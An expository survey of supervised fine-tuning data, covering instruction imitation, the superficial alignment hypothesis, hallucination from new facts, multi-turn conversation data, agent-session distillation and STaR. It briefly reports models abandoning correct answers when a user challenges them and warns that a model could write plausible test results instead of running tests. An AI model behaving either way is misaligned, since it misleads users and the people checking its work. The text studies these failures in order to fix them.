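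*WizardLM* (2023) addressed another weakness of such datasets, that most of their requests were easy. In its method, Evol-Instruct, ChatGPT rewrites each request using one of six operations, picked at random. The table shows how they might change the request "Give me a recipe for lentil soup" (the rewritten requests are invented).

| Operation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Give me a recipe for lentil soup that takes under 30 minutes and contains no onions. |
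| Deepen | How does the type of lentil affect the texture and cooking time of a soup? |
| Make concrete | Give me a recipe for Turkish red lentil soup for six people. |
| Require more reasoning | My lentil soup recipe serves four and I have 35 guests and two 8-litre pots. How many batches do I need? |
| Complicate the input | Here is my pantry as a data file. Which lentil soup can I make from it? |
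| Create a new, rarer request | How do I make Georgian bean stew with walnuts? |

The prompts asked for requests that were only "a bit harder" and limited how many words a rewrite could add, because a dataset full of extremely complex requests might make the student model worse. ChatGPT also wrote the answers. A filter rejected rewrites that added nothing, copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, or led to a short answer containing the word "sorry". Rejected requests went back into the pool for another try. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 requests into 250,000 examples and took 624,000 calls to ChatGPT.

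WizardLM was LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 70,000 of these examples. Vicuna, a model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, was trained on the same number. When ten annotators compared the models' answers, WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points above Vicuna's on a new test set and 3.8 points above it on Vicuna's own test set. WizardLM won fewer comparisons than ChatGPT overall (28.0% to 40.8%) but more on the hardest requests (42.9% to 35.0%).

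It would be surprising if a small student really outdid its own teacher on the hardest requests. The test set had only 218 requests in total, so chance may have played a part. Annotators are also least likely to notice mistakes in answers to hard requests.

### The False Promise study

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether raters were missing something. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this output came from conversations users had posted online. The rest was 27,000 answers from a public dataset comparing ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

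About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The trends were the same when GPT-4 was the judge, though it preferred ChatGPT slightly more. The ratings soon stopped improving as the students got more training data, but they kept rising with the size of the base model.

But training on the broad dataset left benchmark scores flat or lowered them, no matter how much data the students got. This was true on MMLU, on programming problems and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The larger LLaMA model's score on Natural Questions fell from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Only using a larger base model steadily raised the scores.

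Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the students' style came to resemble ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on the resemblance.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
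| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, ChatGPT and a student explained how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers began with an overview, listed differences and ended with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the student's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had little chance of noticing this.

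Training on a narrow dataset did raise accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-answer pairs similar to ten from the Natural Questions validation set. Training on these pairs raised the larger LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27 and the smaller one's from 17 to 22. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence that imitating a teacher on a single task is feasible, but it doesn't show that the students learned the answers from ChatGPT. Six thousand questions can cover only a small part of the test's material. Natural Questions also counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, and the 6,000 examples had short answers in that form. Practice in giving a brief answer from memory probably explains much of the gain. For the same reason, part of the drop after training on conversations may come from wordier answers rather than lost knowledge. Gudibande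 and colleagues also suspected that conversational training data conflicted with the format of the benchmarks.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" advised developers of open models to build better base models and stop collecting imitation data. It said imitation could still be useful if the base model is already strong, because it saves the cost of human-written answers.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

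If fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers changes style and little else, perhaps a small number of good answers from any source would work just as well. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Humans wrote all the answers. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests and answers in a uniform style, so they discarded forum answers that were too short or in the first person, and wrote their own in a consistent tone.

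Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They found its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and Davinci-003's 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in ten live chats from 45% to 76%.

Smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tested which properties of the data mattered. Using unfiltered Stack Exchange answers lowered the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Stack Exchange's varied questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles, although the two sources differ in other ways. Taking up to 16 times as many examples from a single source brought no improvement.

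Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which of its existing formats to use with users. The hypothesis combines three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. They are that facts come from pretraining, that fine-tuning adds no new skills, and that a few examples are enough. The evidence for all three came from ratings of chat answers, the kind of test that had misled people about imitation models.

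### A prompt in place of fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only selects a style, showing the model that style in a prompt should work about as well. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that described a helpful assistant and gave three solved examples. The example answers were friendly and well organised, with numbered points and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the average scores.

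| Base model | Simple template | Prompt with three styled examples | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RL) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RL) |

The style of the prompt mattered, since plainly written examples raised the smaller Llama model only to 3.18. The open models stayed weak at programming and mathematics with or without the prompt, and Lin and colleagues thought such tasks might still need fine-tuning.

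They also compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. For 1,000 answers from the chat version of Llama 2, they checked what the base model would have predicted at each position. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

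These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was continuing an answer it might not have written itself, as in teacher forcing. A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, enough to include a wrong name or number.

### More examples, better skills

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, for mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. They then measured performance on tests with checkable answers. Scores kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and the task. They also used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes in mathematics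 and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes declined steadily as the number of examples grew.

Another experiment trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 examples each. The copy trained on the LIMA data solved 14.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the copy trained on problems of that type solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's instructions for judges, it rated the LIMA-trained model better 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model better 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did rate the more accurate model better.

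A few examples are enough for style, but not for tasks with right answers. It is less clear whether the additional examples taught new skills. A model might need thousands of examples to reliably use an ability it already had, and its scores would rise with more examples in either case.

### Attempts to make the claim precise

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part separately. They froze all of a base Llama 2 model except its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a logit for every token, and trained that layer to match the token probabilities of the chat version. The internal processing stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from a different choice of words at the last layer.

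This reduced toxic and harmful answers to the chat model's level on both safety tests. In mathematics, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, compared with 32.4% for the chat version. Averaged over two model sizes, the new layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on a test of truthfulness.

One of their examples shows why counting the tokens on which models disagree can mislead. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new last layer set out the sum exactly as a chat model would but got $894, while the chat model got the correct total, $694. Even after reading the chat model's working, the base model would have chosen 8 as the first digit. Most of the other tokens on which the base and chat models disagreed affected only the wording.

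One trainable layer is a fairly arbitrary place to draw the line, however. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, saw no reason why superficial knowledge should be only what a single layer can express. They asked how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

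$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \geq \delta\}$$

where $P$ is a computer program that can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, a set of examples on which it fine-tunes the model, or changes to the model's weights. All of these count towards its length after compression, but the model itself and standard software are free. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

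Without any help, the base versions of SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A method for solving word problems in English could not fit into 545 bytes, so nearly all of that ability must have been in the model already. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%. The shortest useful programs were prompts, longer ones fine-tuned the model on a few examples, and the longest stored changes to its weights.

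This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' results quite well, since a little information can improve a score a lot, while the last few points can still take much more. Before SmolLM3 went through post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that developers apply after pretraining, its GSM8K score kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. On the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo 3, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. However, their developers had included the training data for these benchmarks in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

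The new definition is clearer than the old one but harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program or how high a score must be, so no single result could count against the hypothesis. They could also measure only the programs they found, and shorter ones may exist.

### Facts the model does not know

A stronger teacher's answers are likely to contain facts that the student never learned in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues warned that copying such answers might train a student to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea using short questions about people, places and organisations. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

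The researchers first had to find out which questions their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They asked each question with ten different few-shot prompts, taking the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared, which happened for 36% of the questions, and grouped the other facts by how reliably the model got them right. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

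The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them made almost no difference. With further training the model memorised them too, and its other answers got worse. A simple formula described the pattern:

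$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the learned known and learned unknown examples, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is known and half is unknown, learning the unknown half should therefore lower accuracy by about four points. The measured accuracy for this mixture fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The damage extended to questions that the base model had always answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version only on facts that were new to it, and it got 95.6% of these questions right when they stopped training early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations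 in LLMs* (2025) summarizes later work as showing that a model trained on new facts gives the answers it learned a higher probability even in unrelated contexts, which might explain some of these errors.

Stopping training early and removing unknown facts are two remedies. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training no longer lowered its accuracy. The model became more cautious, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

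These findings all come from tests of one model with very short answers. It isn't clear how often an ordinary chat dataset repeats an unknown fact enough times for the model to memorise it, or how to filter a long answer in which only one detail is new. Raghavendra and colleagues were more optimistic about new facts. They found that a Llama 3 model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions could learn recent news events and use them in its reasoning better than the base model could. But they tested whether a model can use new facts, while Gekhman and colleagues were mainly concerned with how learning new facts affects what a model already knows.

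Gekhman and colleagues also found evidence against the strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training only on the facts the model knew best resulted in 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it got right only some of the time resulted in 43.6%. Both datasets had the same size and format, so style can't explain the difference. The choice of examples affected how well the model could retrieve what it had learned in pretraining.

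### What imitation adds

Like the earlier instruction data, chat answers from a stronger model make a student model usable without a carefully written prompt. The students in the False Promise study also became less toxic, because they copied ChatGPT's refusals along with its lists and summaries. Lin and colleagues showed with a prompt that most of this behavior was already available in the base model. A company with an equally good base model can therefore copy at least the manner of a competitor's assistant fairly cheaply.

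The evidence that imitation adds knowledge is weak. Broad collections of ChatGPT's answers didn't improve factual scores, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that training long enough to force facts in does damage. Whether imitation adds skills is less settled. Thousands of examples of one kind of task can improve performance greatly, but very short prompts can also bring out much of the same ability, so most of it probably comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning may still teach the last part of a skill, such as getting the digits of a sum right. The question of skills came up again when teacher models began to supply long reasoning along with their answers.

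## Conversations and agent sessions, from 2023

Most of the examples so far consisted of one request and one answer. A conversation has several of each, and every reply depends on the messages before it. Developers have to decide which replies the model should learn to reproduce and where to get the user's messages. They face both decisions with agent sessions too, in which a model uses tools to work through a task and reads a program's output instead of a user's messages.

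### Which replies count

In an invented conversation, a user asks for a nut-free dinner menu for four, and the assistant asks whether any guest is vegetarian. The user says one is, and the assistant proposes a menu that includes an almond cake. The user objects, and the assistant replaces the cake with a lemon tart. The chat template joins these six messages into one string, and the loss mask determines which tokens contribute to the training loss. Some developers train the model on every assistant reply, while others train it only on the last.

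| Part of the string | Tokens | Every reply | Last reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a menu without nuts | 18 | masked | masked |
| Question about vegetarians | 12 | trained | masked |
| User's answer | 6 | masked | masked |
| Menu with the almond cake | 150 | trained | masked |
| User's objection | 9 | masked | masked |
| Menu with the lemon tart | 40 | trained | trained |

With $x_k$ for the user's $k$-th message, $y_k$ for the reply to it and $K$ for the set of replies that count, the loss is

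$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k \in K} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{k,t} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_{k,<t})$$

Here $K$ is {1, 2, 3} under the first rule and {3} under the second.

Training on every reply gives the model practice in asking a useful question and correcting a mistake, but it also makes the mistake more likely. The almond menu supplies 150 of the 202 trained tokens, so about three quarters of the loss comes from a reply that ignores the user's first message. Training on only the last reply keeps the almond cake in the context, so the model learns to correct the error without learning to make it, but it gets no practice in asking the question.

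Training on every reply also takes less compute. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so a single pass over the string covers all three replies. A developer who trains only on last replies has to split the conversation into three examples to cover the same text, and so processes the opening messages three times. Training on every reply is therefore the natural choice when all the replies are good, but if the early ones are doubtful, it makes more sense to train only on the last.

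Developers normally mask the user's words because the model will never have to write them. Real users make typing errors, leave things out and sometimes send abuse, and a model trained on their messages would learn to produce all of this. It might also carry on past the end of its reply and write the user's next message itself. (A small weight on the request can help in single-turn training, as the experiments with 525 models suggested, but those had no long conversations.)

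### Who wrote each side

The first widely used conversations came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. In March 2023, a team from Berkeley and other universities used them to train Vicuna, computing the loss on all of the chatbot's replies. A month later, the OpenAssistant project released conversations in which volunteers had written both sides. These conversations were structured as trees, with several replies to the same message, and other volunteers rated the replies.

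UltraChat, from Tsinghua University, consists of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and the other the assistant. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are logs of people's conversations with chatbots. The first comes from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots, and the second from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their conversations.

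| Dataset | User's side | Assistant's side | Size | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (Vicuna's selection) | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | about 70,000 conversations | Only exchanges that someone wanted to show others |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | About 71% in English or Spanish; mostly young men |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | about 1.5 million conversations | Users with no real need, who are polite and cooperative |
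| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Website visitors | 25 different models | 1 million conversations | Many hobbyists and researchers testing the models; replies of uneven quality |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1 million conversations | Technically minded, anonymous users; about a tenth of their messages toxic |

Simulated users are cheap, but it is hard to keep them in their role. When the model playing the user in UltraChat was given only the conversation so far, it tended to act as the assistant, so its prompt had to include a reminder that it was the user. Real users don't have this problem, and their logged conversations contain requests for things people really want. But these conversations are short, averaging about two exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M and two and a half in WildChat, so a million of them provide much less practice in long conversations than one might expect.

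Conversation data can be a small part of a general training mixture. In Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with all its training data, 100,000 of the 939,344 SFT examples came from WildChat and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, about 11% in total. Most of the others were single requests, many of them synthetic math and programming problems. The developers kept WildChat because removing it lowered scores slightly on most skills and more clearly on open-ended chat.

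### What dialogue data changes

Dialogue data mainly affects habits that appear only over several turns. The False Promise study found that training on ShareGPT conversations didn't improve factual scores. Adding 30 dialogues was enough for LIMA, so a base model can evidently learn the general pattern of dialogue from very few examples, but particular habits need training data that contain them.

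In the Llama 2 technical report, Touvron and colleagues (2023) found that their early chat models stopped following an initial instruction, such as to play a historical figure or answer in French, after a few turns. To fix this, they attached the instruction to every user message and had the model write the replies. They then deleted the instruction from all messages but the first and used the resulting conversations as training data. The earlier replies no longer matched the prompts that had produced them, so the researchers masked those replies and trained the model only on the last one. In a small human evaluation with personas and hobbies, the model without this training had lost the persona by the sixth turn, while the trained model still kept to it at the twentieth.

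Models also tend to give in when a user objects. In an experiment by Laban and three colleagues (2023), ten models answered classification questions and then received a challenge such as "Are you sure?". They changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Fine-tuning an open model on synthetic conversations in which the assistant resisted unfounded challenges removed about 60% of the drop in accuracy. The data also need conversations in which the user is right, because if the assistant is right in every example, a model can lower its training loss by learning never to back down, even when it is wrong.

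These habits are hard to measure. The MultiChallenge benchmark tests whether a model retains instructions, remembers details, stays consistent with itself and tracks successive versions of a text. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported revising about 54 of the benchmark's tasks to reduce ambiguity and replacing the judge model with one whose judgments are closer to human ratings.

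### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how well models cope with this, using 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o split each instruction into pieces, and the researchers checked the results.

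In one of the mathematics problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the divided version, the user first asked only how long until Jay was ready, then gave at most one more fact per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user and picked the fact that best fitted the conversation. The tested model wasn't told that more information would follow. A conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to add.

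Fifteen models answered three versions of every instruction ten times each, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The first version was the original instruction, the second listed all its pieces in one message, and the third spread the pieces over several turns. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. When the pieces were spread over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

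The models could often still do the task, but not reliably. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores over the ten runs. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16% from the single-message to the multi-turn version, while the gap between the two scores grew by 112%. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the output nearly deterministic, still left a gap of about 30 points in the two models tested this way. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

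The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. If the user hasn't yet said how fast the snowballs melt, a model makes up a rate or ignores melting, gives an answer, and builds on that answer when the real rate arrives. When the user restated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the original instruction. The model had the complete problem in both cases, so its own earlier replies were apparently enough to cause errors.

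A simulated user who reveals one fact at a time is an extreme case, and many real requests leave out less. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when the instruction was split into only two pieces. The simulated user was also more helpful than many real users, because it always supplied everything eventually and never changed the subject.

Newer models still have the problem. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found larger drops in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), even though they used only the four tasks with clear right answers and put the pieces in a logical order, which should have made the conversations easier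 to follow. GPT-5.2 fell from an average of about 91 to 48.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7 to 60.8. Small models have the same weakness. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 86.4 on mathematics in one turn and 54.4 over several.

Liu and colleagues see the early guessing as a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. They argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because a vague message doesn't contain enough information to show what the user means. They put a second model between user and assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6. Their argument is sound for the early turns of a conversation but less convincing for the last, when the user has supplied every fact.

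### Training a model to wait

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) closed most of the gap by training. They split GSM8K problems in the same way and built SFT conversations from them. While facts are missing, the assistant says it needs more information or, later in the conversation, asks for a specific missing detail. These replies vary in wording and length so that the model doesn't just memorise a phrase. A second model checks that each requested detail is missing and necessary. The final answer is a correct one that the student model wrote when it was given the whole problem in a single message.

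SFT raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in multi-turn conversations from 44.7% to 55.6%. The original model scored 71.5% when it received all the facts in one message. The fine-tuned model had learned to wait before answering, but it tended to keep waiting when it could have answered.

A second stage brought it to 71.7%. In this stage, the student writes its own replies to the incomplete messages, then learns to match the original model's token probabilities on the final answer, which is the only part included in the loss. The original model sees the whole problem at once. Using prepared replies in the earlier turns instead of the student's own gave only 60.0%.

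Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the full method recovered between 75% and 100% of the accuracy lost over several turns. Conversations also used up to a third fewer tokens, because the models stopped writing long answers based on guesses. However, the smallest model lost 7.6 points of accuracy on problems given in one message after this training. The main tests used about a hundred mathematics problems and a cooperative simulated user, so the figures may be too optimistic for real conversations. Still, they are evidence that training the assistant can fix the problem.

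### Agent sessions

An agent session is structured like a conversation, except that software takes the user's role after the opening task. In a typical programming session, the model receives a bug report, writes a short thought and a command to search the code, and gets the search results back. It opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, until it submits its changes. A session can run to dozens of steps and more than 30,000 tokens.

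The usual loss mask follows from this. The model trains on its own thoughts and commands, with the task and the tools' replies as context. Masking the tools' replies is important for the same reason as masking the user's messages. A model trained to predict test results might write plausible ones instead of running the tests.

The hard part of collecting agent sessions is getting tasks with a reliable check. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) introduced bugs into 128 Python projects that already had working tests. They asked language models to write bugs, altered code automatically, combined bugs and reversed earlier improvements. They kept the bugs that made at least one passing test fail. A model wrote the bug reports. This produced about 50,000 tasks for $1,360.

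Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers kept only successful sessions, with at most three per task, because repeated solutions to easy tasks had made students worse. Training on the resulting 5,016 sessions raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from about 7% to 40.2%, compared with the teacher's 58.2%. In the later *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), a model's score rose from 22.0% to 64.0% after training on sessions with tasks from real projects.

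Students copy the teacher's way of working as well as its solutions. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller student on sessions in which the bug report contained a failing test, so the teacher had no need to reproduce the bug. That student tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of the 500 test problems, compared with 379 for a student trained on ordinary reports, which also solved slightly more problems.

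The main student also repeated commands much more often than its teacher. In more than 25% of its sessions, it issued the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, usually to display one part of a file after another, compared with under 4% of the teacher's sessions. Sessions with such a run failed 89% of the time. A likely reason is that once the student went off track, it faced situations that were absent from the successful sessions used to train it.

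### Successful and failed sessions

Discarding failed sessions removes most of the data when the teacher usually fails, and a failed session may still contain many good steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested the value of those steps on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed sessions from the SWE-smith collection, with the same student model. They ran each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

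| Training sessions | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| 5,000 failed (average of three trainings) | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| All 10,000 | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| All 10,000, with harmful steps in failed sessions masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Training on failed sessions alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The original model could hardly work in this setting, and a session that ends in a wrong fix still shows how to search a project, edit a file and submit a result. But adding failed sessions to the successful ones lowered the score by 2.4 points, even though it doubled the data.

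For the last row, Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the steps of the failed sessions, and those labelled harmful were left out of the loss. They stayed in the context, so the student could still train on the recovery from them, as with the almond cake. This made the student slightly more reliable. It scored 1.3 points higher than with the successful sessions alone, but the number of problems it solved at least once in seven attempts did not rise. Better labels might bring a larger gain, since Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps among 444 that the researchers had labelled by hand.

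Stronger student models have less to learn from failed sessions. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model reconstruct scientific programs from examples of their inputs and outputs, then trained Qwen3.8-27B on the sessions. Before training, Qwen scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. It scored 53.6% after training on successful sessions and 46.8% after training on the same number of tokens from the teacher's failed sessions. Qwen could already use the tools, so it probably had little to learn from the failed sessions except their mistakes.

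Fine-tuning on unfiltered agent sessions can make a model much worse. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the large model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 on five agent and programming benchmarks before fine-tuning, 0.205 after fine-tuning on unfiltered sessions and 0.421 after fine-tuning on filtered ones.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, seem to contradict these results, finding that strict checking made almost no difference. Their teacher model changes a project and describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. They measure how many lines of the first version reappear in the second, instead of running tests. Sessions selected this way trained students as well as fully verified ones, and their 32-billion-parameter model reached 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. However, an unverified session may still have succeeded, because two competent programmers can make the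 same improvement with different lines of code, and many of the tasks were open-ended changes with no single correct result.

A session that passes its tests can also contain bad steps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that SFT trains the student on every step of a session, including the pointless searches and unfounded guesses that preceded a correct fix. Some developers therefore repair sessions instead of just selecting them. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers used a preliminary model to find decisions that tended to lead to failure. They then created similar situations, obtained better actions for them given the same history, and added these to the complete sessions.

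## From short worked solutions to long reasoning traces, 2022 to 2025

Before developers filtered agent sessions by success, researchers filtered model-written solutions to simpler tasks such as school mathematics, where a program can compare the final number with the known answer. Most question datasets have answers but no reasoning, so in 2022 and 2023 researchers had models write the missing steps, usually a few sentences per question, instead of paying people to write them. From late 2024, reasoning models wrote traces of thousands of tokens per question, and other developers began to train their own models on these traces.

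### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked solutions. They then ran a loop:

1. Put the worked solutions in the prompt and have the model write a solution and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new solution. Keep it if it arrives at that answer.
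4. Remove the hints and fine-tune the original base model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model as the writer, until scores stop rising.

Suppose Nina buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8, and the question is how many she has left. The model writes "3 + 12 = 15, and 15 − 8 = 7", and the program discards this solution because it is wrong. On the second try, the prompt includes the answer, 28, as a hint, and the model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 8 = 28". The training example is the question without the hint, followed by this solution. Fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to multiply when a question involves several boxes of something.

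Without the hints, the model would train only on questions it could already solve, and it would stop improving once it solved no new ones. But the program checks only the answer, so it would also have kept "12 + 8 + 8 = 28" if the model had written that. Lucky answers are a bigger problem in multiple-choice tests, where a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied solutions at a higher temperature instead of giving hints. This produced more solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

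The loop is closely related to RL. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r_i, \hat y_i) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)} \big[\, \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i) \,\big]$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its right answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the solution and answer the model wrote. The term in brackets is the ordinary SFT update for a solution with the right answer and zero for any other. SFT on a model's own correct solutions is therefore a rough form of RL. It is rough because the model takes many steps on one batch of solutions before writing new ones, and because the hinted solutions come from a different prompt.

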